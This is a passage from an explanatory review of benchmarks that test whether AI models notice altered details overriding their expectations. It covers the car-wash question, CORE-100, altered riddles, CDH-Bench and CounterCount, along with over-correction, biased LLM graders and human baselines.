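For the third study, Li and colleagues rebuilt the scenarios under stricter rules. The two versions in each pair had to differ by a single fact that reversed the answer people prefer, and their lengths could differ by no more than two words. In the car-wash question, for example, an edit might change "my car is parked here" to "my car is parked there".

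Trained annotators then answered the questions, five for each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five raters chose the intended answer to each version and two auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidates, 100 became the benchmark, CORE-100. Testers can easily be wrong about a requirement. One rejected scenario assumed that household bleach is no use in a swimming pool, and another assumed that jewelry stores don't replace watch batteries, although many do.

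Ten models answered each prompt seven times in July 2026, choosing between two labelled options. The table shows their results alongside the raters' answers.

| | Correct on conflict items | Over-correction on control items | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 93.8% |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 91.3% |
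| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 18.4% | 90.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 19.2% | 89.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 22.6% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 24.9% | 82.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 23.7% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 70.5% |

All ten models over-corrected more often than they missed, so scoring only the conflict items overstated every model's score by 4 to 11 points. Adding the controls also changed the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes on the conflict items, which alone would have put it first, but it dropped to fourth among the models because it over-corrected on 18.4% of the controls. DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second, and GPT-5.4 fell from seventh to ninth.

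GPT-OSS-120B seemed to favor the easy option in HOB, but here it over-corrected more often than it missed. Its apparent tendency so depends on how the testers wrote the controls, which is a good reason to prefer the closely matched pairs.

Presence was again the hardest requirement. GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time on the 16 presence items and 100% of the time on the other 84, or 92% overall. A tester who had written only presence questions, like the car-wash one, would have reported 47%.

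The human scores are a weak baseline because they come from the same ratings that decided which pairs to keep. Every pair kept had at least 80% agreement on both versions, so the raters' balanced accuracy could not have been below 80%, however people in general would have scored. The same 22 raters also took part in all three rounds of checking and saw revised versions of 40 scenarios they had already rated. DeepSeek V4 Pro's narrow lead over the raters therefore doesn't show that it does better than people. The researchers acknowledge that showing this would require new raters who had no part in choosing the items.

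Raters also found the controls a little less natural than the conflict items, giving them average scores of 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5, compared with 4.0 to 4.2. People rarely mention that the car they want to wash is already at the car wash, so a model may treat such a detail as a mistake and answer the more usual question. This could explain some of the over-correction, though the raters read the same sentences and mostly had no trouble with them. All the scenarios are in English, and the researchers drafted them with Claude, though neither of the two Claude models tested scored highest.

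### Fixes that a one-sided test would approve

Changing the prompt can raise accuracy on conflict items just by making a model more inclined to give the unusual answer. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of several prompts. With no instructions, it never gave the correct answer, "drive". When a prompt made it write out the situation, task, action and result before answering, it said "drive" 85% of the time. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), reports 100 correct answers out of 100 from Sonnet 4.6 with this method. But when the same instructions were part of a longer prompt written for a real product, the rate was 0% in one case and 30% in another.

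Both of these tests used a single question whose answer is always "drive", so a prompt that made the model recommend driving everywhere would have scored perfectly. In the follow-up, all 100 responses also mentioned that the car must be at the car wash. This is some evidence that the model wasn't just recommending driving everywhere, but a model might mention this even when the car is already there.

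Li and colleagues tested three similar prompts on CORE-100 with four models. The prompts told the model to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, or to break the goal into steps. After a correction for the number of tests, only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model raised selectivity by more than chance could explain. That was DeepSeek R1 with the prompt to break the goal into steps, which gained 0.041. The models had little room to improve on the conflict items, where Claude Opus 4.6 already scored 100%, but plenty on the controls.

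Scoring only the conflict items would have hidden the harm some prompts did. Listing the conditions raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on conflict items by 0.4 points but raised its over-correction by 4.9 points. In a fourth prompt, which they treated separately, the researchers asked the model to imagine that the most prominent thing or place in the question was unavailable. This prompt left DeepSeek R1's accuracy on conflict items almost unchanged but raised its over-correction by 30.8 points.

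An overall score can mislead in the other direction. On HOB, the instruction to list conditions raised Llama 4 Scout's share of prompts with ten correct responses from 51.2% to 57.8%. The gain came from the controls, where its score rose by 29.8 points. Its score on the conflict items fell by 9.9 points, so the higher overall score does not show progress on hidden requirements.

These results cover one wording of each prompt on four models, so a better prompt may exist.

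### Graders that know too much

CORE-100 makes models choose between two options, so a simple program can read the answers, and at least 99.3% of each model's responses fit the format. But this format excludes much of what real advice contains, such as recommending one option while explaining when the other would be better. Testers who want open-ended answers usually have another language model grade them, and the grader can be biased against one half of a pair.

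Li and colleagues demonstrated this by having GPT-5.4 grade 480 responses that the program had already scored, using instructions that included the hidden requirement as it applied to the conflict item. The program had scored 96 of the 120 control responses correct, and the judge marked 95 of those wrong. A judge that has just read that the car must be at the car wash will tend to reject "walk", even if the car is already there in the question. These instructions would have raised the measured over-correction rate from 20% to 99%. With neutral instructions, the same judge agreed with the program on all 480 responses.

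HOB's own judge, Qwen3-32B, had a safer setup because its instructions indicated when a requirement had been removed. Two people who regraded 300 responses agreed with it about 90% of the time overall, but agreement was lowest on the controls, at 86.8% for one and 74.7% for the other. HOB's scores for control items are therefore less certain than its scores for conflict items.

Biased grading may also explain why two papers by some of the same researchers disagree sharply. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested the same four kinds of prompt on scenarios from HOB, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. They found that every prompt increased over-correction, by 42 to 48 points on average, and concluded that prompting can't fix the problem. For Claude Opus 4.6, thinking step by step increased over-correction by 40 points in their data but by 1.3 points on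 CORE-100. For GPT-OSS-120B, the increases were 64 points and zero.

Neither paper explains the difference. The items were not the same, which could be the cause, but a judge that penalised correct control answers would also produce this pattern. One table in the paper by Li, Krishnan and Padman gives Claude Opus 4.6 an accuracy of −0.02 on control items, which is impossible, so at least part of the scoring went wrong. The program-scored results are more reliable.

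Their paper also has evidence that doesn't rely on a judge. They trained a simple classifier on the internal states of two open models to tell conflict prompts from control prompts, and it was 94.5% accurate for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. The classifier may have picked up differences in wording rather than the requirement itself. In a stronger test, they took the internal state a model produced when the prompt stated the requirement and copied it into a run where the prompt did not. In Qwen3-14B this moved the preference strongly toward the right answer, by 6.4 on the same logarithmic scale as the walk-or-drive score, and had little effect on controls. In GPT-OSS-20B it did almost nothing. Similar failures may therefore have different causes in different models, though the researchers tried the copying at only one layer of each.

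Judges also have priors, which matter most when documents have been altered. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a question, a reference answer and a response, and told them to grade the response by the reference. When they replaced the true reference with an unrelated answer of the same type, GPT-4o's grading accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Most of the errors were rejections of responses that matched the new reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, but larger judges were not consistently more reliable than smaller ones, and some were less reliable. A judge with this weakness could mark a model wrong for correctly reporting an altered document.

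Judges can also rely too heavily on the reference. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes judges marking down valid solutions that differ from the reference. This resembles the failure on CORE-100's controls, where the judge relied on information that did not apply to the item.

### The same question for pictures

*CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a different set of measures for vision-language models. It has 300 pairs of generated pictures, each with one version that violates common sense and one that doesn't. A third of the pairs concern counts, such as a hand with six fingers. Another third concern relations, such as mice hunting a cat, and the rest concern attributes, such as a blue banana. Eight models answered a yes-or-no question and a multiple-choice question about each picture.

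Their main measure is the drop, which is accuracy on control pictures minus accuracy on conflict pictures. They also divide the drop by accuracy on the control pictures, to compare models that differ in that accuracy. A third measure, which they call the commonsense collapse rate, is the share of wrong answers to conflict pictures that match the common-sense answer.

The drop can't replace selectivity. With two possible answers, selectivity is the sum of the two accuracies minus 1, while the drop is the difference between them, so a model that guesses has no drop. On the yes-or-no questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.3% on the conflict pictures and 87.7% on the controls, a drop of −2.7 points. The next-best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 83.7% and 91.3%, a drop of 7.7 points. Their drops differ by about 10 points, but their balanced accuracies are 89.0% and 87.5%. Chen and colleagues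 note that Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest control accuracy of the eight models, which shrinks its drop, and suggest that it may be more likely to answer "no" when a question mentions something odd.

The results for GPT-5.4 reverse the pattern from CORE-100. On these yes-or-no questions, it got 63.7% of the conflict pictures and 93.3% of the controls right, for a balanced accuracy of 78.5%. The conflict pictures alone therefore understate its paired score by about 15 points, whereas the conflict items in CORE-100 overstated it by 11. This model errs mostly toward the expected answer with pictures but toward the unusual one with everyday plans. A tester without controls therefore can't correct the score by assuming that the bias always runs in the same direction.

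A multiple-choice question has more than one wrong answer, and the collapse rate, unlike selectivity, measures what share of a model's errors on conflict pictures are common-sense answers. Multiplying the collapse rate by the share of conflict pictures the model got wrong gives the prior-following rate. On the multiple-choice questions, Kimi K2.5 got 64.7% of the conflict pictures right, and 85.8% of its errors were common-sense answers. GPT-5.4 got 58.9% right, and 73.2% of its errors were common-sense answers. Both therefore have a prior-following rate of about 30%, although the collapse rate alone would make Kimi K2.5 look more dependent on its prior. GPT-5.4 scored lower because it gave other wrong answers about 11% of the time, compared with 5% for Kimi K2.5.

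The format of the questions affects all of these measures. Average accuracy on the conflict pictures was 75.2% for yes-or-no questions and 66.9% for multiple choice. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to direct competition from the common-sense option, but a guess is also less likely to be right with four options. A model that knew the answer for half of the pictures and guessed the rest would score 75% on yes-or-no questions and 62.5% on multiple choice, even if it relied on the prior equally in both.

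The yes-or-no questions also name the anomaly, as in "Does the mouth have 2 rows of teeth and not 3 rows?", which reveals what to look for. Some of the multiple-choice questions even ask what is unusual about the picture, which implies that something is. The researchers use the same wording for the control, where nothing is unusual and the right answer is that both hands have five fingers. A model that picks six fingers there may have miscounted, or it may have relied on the question's false premise.

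## Ambiguous questions and the comparison with people

Most people who are asked what is unusual about a picture will start looking for something unusual, even if there is nothing to find. They also correct slips of wording, often without noticing. If someone asks for the minutes of next Tuesday's meeting, a helpful colleague will rightly ignore the literal request and send last Tuesday's.

A model that gives the expected answer to a conflict item may have overlooked the altered words, or it may have made a reasonable guess at what the asker meant. A test that scores only the answer counts both as the same error.

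### How listeners guess what a speaker meant

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people treat conversation as cooperative. Under this *cooperative principle*, listeners assume that a speaker is truthful, relevant and clear, and gives as much information as they need but no more. This leads them to fill in ordinary details, since a cooperative speaker would have mentioned anything unusual, and to look for another reading when a remark seems pointless.

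The *noisy-channel* account of comprehension deals with slips. Speakers drop words and listeners mishear them, so the sentence that arrives may differ from the one the speaker intended. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* describes the listener's task with Bayes' rule:

P(intended | received) ∝ P(received | intended) × P(intended)

A listener weighs how easily each possible message could have turned into the words they heard and how likely someone is to send that message.

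Read literally, "The mother gave the candle the daughter" means that the candle received the daughter. The speaker may instead have meant "gave the candle to the daughter" and dropped the "to". If speakers meant that the daughter received the candle 10,000 times as often as they meant the reverse, and dropped "to" once in 500 sentences, a slip would be 20 times as likely as the literal meaning (10,000 divided by 500). If they dropped it only once in 50,000 sentences, the literal meaning would be five times as likely.

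In *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013) confirmed four predictions of this account. People leaned toward the plausible meaning, especially when a small edit to the sentence would produce it. They were readier to assume that the speaker had dropped a word than added one. This makes sense because a speaker can drop only the few words in the sentence but could add any of thousands, so any particular addition is unlikely. People made more repairs when the setting seemed noisier, and fewer when odd messages were more common. In *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), the listener's estimate of noise also depends on how reliably the particular speaker keeps to standard wording.

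Language models showed a similar pattern early on. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) reports that the December 2022 version of ChatGPT gave nonliteral readings of 92% of implausible sentences like the one about the candle. It did so less often for sentences like "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", where the listener has to assume the "to" was added by mistake.

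On this account, the expected answer is the right response to a conflict item whenever the asker has probably made a slip. Listeners should interpret questions more literally once they notice that odd ones are common, as in a test full of altered items. But a model that gets each item in a separate conversation can't detect this pattern.

### Riddles with the trick removed

The fullest comparison between people and models on altered questions is the riddle test by Fascendini and colleagues. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a literal answer would be correct. In the test's version of the cowboy riddle, the cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday. The answer to another riddle is something that has keys but can't open locks (a piano), which the altered version changes to something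 that has keys and can open locks.

Nine models answered every item ten times, with instructions to give "one definitive answer" and a one-sentence explanation. None ran in reasoning mode. The researchers turned it off for Qwen3.5 because its responses kept timing out. One hundred adults from Princeton University's participant pool each answered six items on paper, three of each kind, with no time limit.

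The last column of the table comes from a separate memorisation check. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word.

| | Genuine riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Riddles recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
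| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| All nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | |

People and models had opposite difficulties. On altered riddles, 90.8% of the models' errors came from looking for a trick, while on genuine riddles, 57.6% of people's errors came from taking the riddle literally. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception, scoring above the human average on both kinds of riddle.

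Models that recalled more of the riddles solved more of the genuine ones but fewer of the altered ones. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving the genuine version were 43% higher and its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower. But good recall didn't make failure on the altered versions inevitable. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 recalled the same number of riddles almost word for word, yet their scores on the altered versions were 51 points apart.

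The marking also affected the scores. The researchers had planned to accept only one intended answer to each item, but found that other answers sometimes worked. Three girls who share an umbrella and stay dry might be out on a day without rain, which is the riddle's solution, or might just have a big umbrella. The scores above come from permissive marking, which accepts such alternatives. Under strict marking, people scored 36.7% on the genuine riddles and 77.4% on the altered ones, and the models' gap was also slightly larger, so the main finding holds either way. Permissive marking also avoids some unfair penalties for models, such as marking down the needlessly clever but valid answer that the horse is called Sunday and the cowboy left on it on Monday.

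Some items still don't fit the answer key's labels neatly. The key labels the answers to several genuine riddles as literal, including the one about something that looks and behaves like a cat but isn't one (a kitten). One altered item mentions a railroad crossing, then asks whether the reader can spell "that" without any T's. The answer labeled literal still depends on the pun, because it treats "that" as the word itself.

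A bigger limitation of the comparison with people is that the researchers excluded eight human trials because the participant already knew the riddle, but kept the models' answers to riddles the models had memorised. The remaining participants scored low on the genuine riddles, which suggests that few of them knew the solutions. Someone who has never heard that the horse is called Sunday has no trick answer to suppress when the cowboy leaves on Monday. The 80.5% therefore shows that the altered riddles are clear to people who are new to them, but not how well people who know the originals by heart would do, and that second group would be the closer match for Claude Opus 4.6.

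The participants also saw several items in one sitting, so they could notice that some had no trick. Each model response came from a separate request.

### Whether the models' guess is a rational one

Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that looking for a trick is a sensible statistical bet if nearly every text that looks like a riddle has a trick answer. They reply that even if the behaviour is rational, models still don't evaluate a problem's content to see whether it needs a trick.

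Their data contradict the strongest version of that conclusion, which is that the models ignored content completely. If they had, they would have looked for a trick equally often in both versions. They did so in 82.7% of responses to the genuine riddles and 49.7% of responses to the altered ones. The rate fell further for people, from 63.3% to 11.6%, and furthest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from about 98% to 3%. Most of the models seem to take the changed words into account but give them too little weight.

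The objection has its own weakness, because it is based on how common each riddle is and ignores the wording of the question. Suppose 1,000 people ask about the cowboy, 990 of them wanting the famous riddle and 10 the altered one. If one in a hundred of the first group writes "Monday" by mistake, about ten messages contain "Monday" by mistake and ten contain it on purpose, so the two readings are equally likely. If only one in a thousand makes that mistake, the literal reading is about ten times as likely. So even when 99% of askers want the famous riddle, the trick answer is the better bet only if more than about 1% of them write "Monday" by mistake.

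A slip is more believable in some items than in others. A writer could easily type the wrong day in the cowboy riddle. The original map riddle describes something that has cities without houses, forests without trees and water without fish, while the altered version describes something that has all six. Nobody drops three negations by accident, so a listener who allows for slips should still answer "Earth". If models were making sensible repairs, they would do much better on the altered map riddle than on the altered cowboy one. Comparing accuracy across the 30 pairs, grouped by the size of the edit, would test this.

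Other evidence suggests that some misreadings are lapses. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026), models read implausible sentences either alone or while doing arithmetic. When doing arithmetic, they more often rejected the implausible meaning that the sentence actually expressed, even for sentences they had understood without the extra task. Doing arithmetic should not change whether a listener thinks a speaker has made a slip. Relying on the prior may still be the best policy for a reader who has taken in the words poorly, but the mistake is then in the reading rather than in what the speaker said.

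Cooperative reading partly excuses the models' mistakes. Nine of the 30 altered riddles still end by asking how something ordinary is possible. In one, someone takes 3 of the reader's 10 peaches, and the reader has to explain how 7 can be left. People rarely ask such questions sincerely, so a listener who assumes the question has a point will look for a hidden difficulty. In conversation, a good reply might be that nothing needs explaining and that the asker may be thinking of a well-known riddle. The instruction to give one definitive answer discouraged such replies, and the researchers excluded responses that wavered between a literal and an inventive reading.

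### The car-wash question put to 10,000 people

The car-wash question isn't adapted from a famous one, so the model can't be recalling a solution. In February 2026, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reported Opper's results from models and people. In Opper's version, the speaker wants to wash their car, says the car wash is 50 metres away, and asks, "Should I walk or drive?" The models had to choose one option and give a reason.

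When Opper asked each model once, 42 of the 53 chose "walk". When it asked each model ten times, five always chose "drive", 33 never did, and 15 varied. In total, the models chose "drive" in 106 of the 530 runs, or 20%. A separate company, Rapidata, gave 10,000 people the same forced choice, and 71.5% chose "drive".

Some of the correct answers came with reasoning that had little to do with washing a car. Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" in the single run and gave the argument that walking burns calories, producing food pollutes, and driving 50 metres is therefore cleaner. In the ten later runs it repeated the argument but answered "walk" every time.

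Wunderlich notes that GPT-5, which chose "drive" in seven of ten runs, was about as reliable as the average person. But GPT-5's score shows how much one system's answers to the same question vary, while each person answered only once. The human score of 71.5% could mean that most people would always get the question right and the rest would always get it wrong, or that everyone is somewhat unreliable.

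Inattention makes the human figure harder to interpret. Wunderlich describes the participants as having "two buttons and no time to think". People who press a button at random choose "drive" half the time. If 20% of the participants did this, then about 77% of the attentive ones chose "drive". If 57% did, all of the attentive ones could have chosen it. Asking the same 10,000 people a control question about a bakery 50 metres away would have narrowed this range. Nearly all attentive people would choose to walk there, so the share who chose "drive" would help show how many were pressing at random.

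The human figure weakens the article's claim that any person instinctively knows the answer. It also differs from the 96.5% that human raters scored on CORE-100's conflict items, but the researchers had kept only the items on which those raters agreed.

### Whether the question leaves something out

An *underspecified question* leaves out information needed to settle which answer is right. People arguing online about the car-wash question soon began to debate whether it was underspecified. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes sceptics who treated the wrong answers as proof that AI isn't intelligent, and others who blamed the people who wrote the prompt.

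The question doesn't say where the car is, so *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) has to add that as a premise when it derives the answer "drive". Washing the car requires a car wash, and the car has to be there. The car is currently with its owner and not at the car wash, so any workable plan has to move it.

The blog post *The Car Wash Test* defends the question on Gricean grounds. A cooperative speaker would mention it if the car were somewhere unusual or wouldn't start, so the listener should assume that the car works and is with its owner. The post is more critical of an earlier version that circulated online, which gave the distance from home to the car wash and asked whether to walk or drive, but didn't say why the person was going. Someone who works at the car wash could sensibly ask that, and "walk" would be good advice.

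Grice's principle can also support the opposite conclusion. Someone standing next to a dirty car has no reason to ask how to get it to a car wash. If the question is sincere, perhaps the owner left the car there that morning for cleaning and wants to know how to go and collect it. This reading isn't absurd. Suppose 95% of people who want their car washed have it with them, and one in 1,000 of them would ask this question, compared with one in 20 of the others. Among every 100,000 such people, 95 would ask with the car beside them and 250 with the car elsewhere, so the car of someone who asked would more likely be elsewhere.

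A third kind of asker, though, is testing the model. After the question went viral, testers probably sent it far more often than car owners did, and they wanted the answer "drive".

Few of the explanations suggest that the models had worked out any such alternative. According to Wunderlich, the argument in every wrong answer was that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Wu and colleagues reproduce an answer that calls the question trickier than it sounds, then recommends walking unless the person has mobility issues. Claude Opus 4.5 came closest to the alternative reading when it advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, which would make sense if the car were already there.

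The models' choices alone can't show what they assumed. Li and colleagues found that hiding or contradicting the distance moved all seven models they tested toward driving, while changing the goal had smaller and inconsistent effects. A model would behave this way if it overlooked the purpose of the trip, or if it assumed the car was already at the car wash, since the trip would then be like any other errand.

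Supplying the missing information tests the effect of ambiguity more directly. Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user profile with the car's model, its location and whether it was parked. Correct answers rose from 0% to 30%, or six of 20 trials. If doubt about the car's location had been the main problem, the profile should have prevented most of the errors. The result suggests that ambiguity was only part of the cause, though this was a small test of one model, and a model may give less weight to a profile than to the question.

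A model could also ask where the car is. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, thinks this would quickly become annoying, and IBM's Marina Danilevsky agrees that nobody wants constant questions. But for this item, the model could cover both readings in one sentence by saying to drive unless the car is already there. Opper forced a choice between two words, so the scored answer could not include that sentence.

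### When people follow their own priors

People also give the answer they expect even when the question leaves nothing out. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, asked 24 students whether conclusions followed from short passages. The students had to assume that everything in the passage was true and say yes only if the conclusion necessarily followed. One argument was that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true in real life but doesn't follow, because the premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette.

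| Share of students who accepted the conclusion | Believable | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| It follows from the premises | 92% | 46% |
| It does not follow | 92% | 8% |

The students were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed, but 27% of the time when they conflicted. Selectivity, the difference between how often they accepted valid and invalid arguments, was 0.38 for unbelievable conclusions and zero for believable ones, where they accepted both kinds equally often. In a later experiment with 32 students, the instructions put more stress on logical necessity, but accuracy on the conflicting problems was still 43%. Evans and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding the task was not a plausible explanation for the errors.

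Psychologists call this *belief bias*. In *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, Cruz, Hayes and colleagues question the sharp contrast between logic and belief. Theories that treat reasoning as probabilistic don't need that contrast. In daily life, a conclusion's believability is often useful evidence about the argument for it. But the students were told to set that evidence aside, and they mostly didn't.

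Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, ran similar problems on people and on five language models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. The easiest task was to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". People and models were nearly always right, and the content made little difference. On syllogisms like those of Evans and colleagues, believable conclusions misled both people and models.

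The hardest task was the Wason selection task, in which the reader chooses which cards to turn over to check a rule. For example, the rule might be that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, and the four cards might show D, F, 3 and 7. The right choice is D and 7, because only a D paired with something other than 3 can break the rule, but people often choose D and 3. A realistic rule, such as a minimum drinking age, makes the problem easier. People in this study did no better than chance overall. The slowest 15% did better than chance, but only on the realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than the people, and they also did better with realistic rules.

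On the two easier tasks, people and models also tended to get the same individual problems wrong, even after the researchers allowed for whether the content was believable. The researchers suggest that models may have copied human errors from their training text, or that people and models may both have learned to rely on beliefs because most of what they encounter is believable.

This looks like the opposite of the riddle results, where people and models made different errors. A likely reason is that people and models share the belief that cigarettes are addictive, whereas the models had memorised riddles that most participants didn't know. If so, human and model errors should be similar when both have the same prior and differ when only one has it. Giving the altered riddles to people who know the originals well would test this.

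### What a human baseline can settle about an item

A high human score is good evidence that an item is readable. People counted almost perfectly on the edited pictures in *CounterCount*, so the edits were visible. For the altered riddles, 80.5% of people's answers were correct, so the wording can't have been hopelessly confusing.

A low human score is harder to interpret. The syllogisms had definite answers and clear instructions, but students got most of the conflicting ones wrong. Dropping every item that people do badly on would therefore remove some fair questions along with the ambiguous ones.

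Agreement also doesn't always identify the right answer. About 22 of the 24 students accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions. An answer key based on a majority vote would have marked those arguments as valid, but whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on what most people think. Majority opinion is better evidence of what a speaker meant, because speakers rely on conventions that most listeners share. If most people take "I want to wash my car" to mean that the car is with its owner, that is a strong reason to read it that way.

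The baseline also depends on who took part and under what conditions. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) advises researchers to specify which human population they use as a reference. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions, answer format and tools as the models. Published baselines often lack the details needed to check this. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on vision benchmarks, of which 49 gave a human baseline and only one stated a time limit for the people. Time can make a big difference, as it did for the people who counted legs in the VLMBias pictures.

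To find out whether an item is fair, testers also need to know how people understood it. Fascendini and colleagues separated literal readings from inventive ones by having participants explain each answer. Opper could have asked the 28.5% who chose "walk" where they thought the car was. If most had said it was already at the car wash, the question would be ambiguous for a substantial minority of people. But if most had placed it at home and then changed their answer, they would have overlooked the same thing as the models.

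## What hints, stated facts and longer reasoning change

Testers can also find out why a model fails an item by adding one form of help, keeping the picture or question the same, and comparing the scores before and after. They need to add the same help to the matching control items to reveal any over-correction.

Researchers have tried four main kinds of help: a general warning that something may be odd, a reference picture for comparison, a statement of the relevant fact or rule, and more reasoning before the answer. In Bayesian terms, a warning should weaken the prior, while a reference picture should strengthen the evidence. A stated fact or rule can be enough to determine the answer. More reasoning adds no information, but it may help a model use what it already has.

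### Warning models about altered pictures

*CounterCount* suits this kind of experiment because its image pairs are closely matched. For each of 554 pairs, Alzahrani and colleagues had Google's image model Nano-Banana draw an ordinary picture and then change the number of one kind of part, keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background the same. People checked every pair and had the faulty ones redrawn. The 379 subjects include giraffes, cars, flags and the Starbucks logo. Models chose among four counts, which always included the usual count and the edited one. The researchers turned on reasoning mode only when they were testing its effect.

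Without help, the 16 models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones, but results varied widely by subject. Models gave the usual count for 73% of the edited bugs and only 9% of the edited buildings. That makes sense if the errors come from priors, since insects have a fixed number of legs while the number of chimneys on a cottage varies. Larger models mostly did better than smaller ones from the same family, though the best of those highlighted in the paper, Gemma-4-31B, got only 64.6% of the edited pictures right.

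The researchers then told the models that some images were digitally altered, that counts might be unrealistic, and that they should count only what they saw. Average accuracy on the edited pictures rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%, and the share of expected answers fell by 4.8 points. Accuracy on the normal pictures hardly changed, so the warning didn't cause much over-correction. But the warning closed only about a tenth of the 42-point gap between the two kinds of picture.

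A model that adjusted its expectations after the warning should have changed its answers more often, if it also had good evidence from the picture. In the earlier example of the five-legged dog, prior odds of 999 to 1 for four legs outweighed visual evidence of 100 to 1 for five. If a warning raised the model's estimate of five-legged dogs to one in ten, the prior odds for four legs would drop to 9 to 1, and the same evidence would favour five legs by about 11 to 1. But if the evidence were only 5 to 1, four legs would still be the better answer. The small effect of the warning could therefore mean that the models barely adjusted their expectations, or that they got too little evidence from the picture for the adjustment to change their answers.

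People scored 97.5% on the edited pictures without the warning and 97.8% with it. Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that people count from the image and don't need the warning. But everyone in the study had first passed a trial of ten pictures, six of them edited, including a three-legged cat and a dog with two tails. Anyone who answered from habit would have failed it. So even the people who got no warning had already learned to expect strange pictures, while the models had no such preparation.

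The human scores also come from majority votes. If 25 people each counted correctly 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. The scores therefore don't show how often one unprepared person would miss an edit.

### Evidence that models have but underuse

Alzahrani and colleagues tested whether recognising the subject causes the errors by blurring everything except the parts to be counted. A model could still count a parrot's legs but was less likely to recognise the parrot. Accuracy on the edited pictures rose by 4.3 points, the same gain as with the warning. The researchers point out that blurring can't hide the subject completely, because the shape of a leg or a feather may still suggest a bird. Blurring also shows the model where to look, since only the counted parts are sharp, so some of the gain may come from that rather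 than from reduced recognition.

They also measured *attention*, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of a model's computation. For each edited picture, they recorded the weight on the counted parts when the model produced its answer. The weight was 35.2% higher for correct answers than for wrong ones in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 19.6% higher in Gemma-3-4B. This doesn't show that low attention causes errors, because a large, obvious extra ear might both receive more attention and be easier to count.

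So the researchers directly increased the model's attention to the relevant part of the picture. A model computes a score for each part of the input and turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. Adding log α to a part's score multiplies its weight by α before the model rescales the weights to sum to 1. For example, if a parrot's legs receive 5% of the attention and α is 3, their share rises to 15/(15 + 95), or about 14%. The researchers did this in the 5% to 10% of attention components that already focused most on the right region. In some runs, they also removed all attention to the rest of the picture.

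All 14 open-weight models improved, by 3.3 points on average, with gains ranging from 0.9 points for Gemma-4-31B to 5.8 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The models received no new information, so they must already have had some evidence that they weren't using. This agrees with what Vo and colleagues found in a small LLaVA model, whose vision encoder registered the fifth leg that the full model failed to report.

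However, the researchers recovered only a small part of the gap, even though they relied on hand-drawn boxes to locate the counted parts. They also tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best result, which they describe as an upper bound. Underused evidence explains some of the errors, but this experiment can't show that it explains most of them.

### Putting the original picture beside the edited one

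Someone checking an advertisement might also upload the original product photo. *Seeing What Is Actually There* tests something similar with PriVE-Bench, which has five kinds of edited pictures: missing parts, changed counts, altered fashion logos, altered everyday objects, and brain scans in which the tumour comes from a different type of scan. Eight models saw each edited picture alone and then together with the original, under neutral labels that didn't reveal which was the original.

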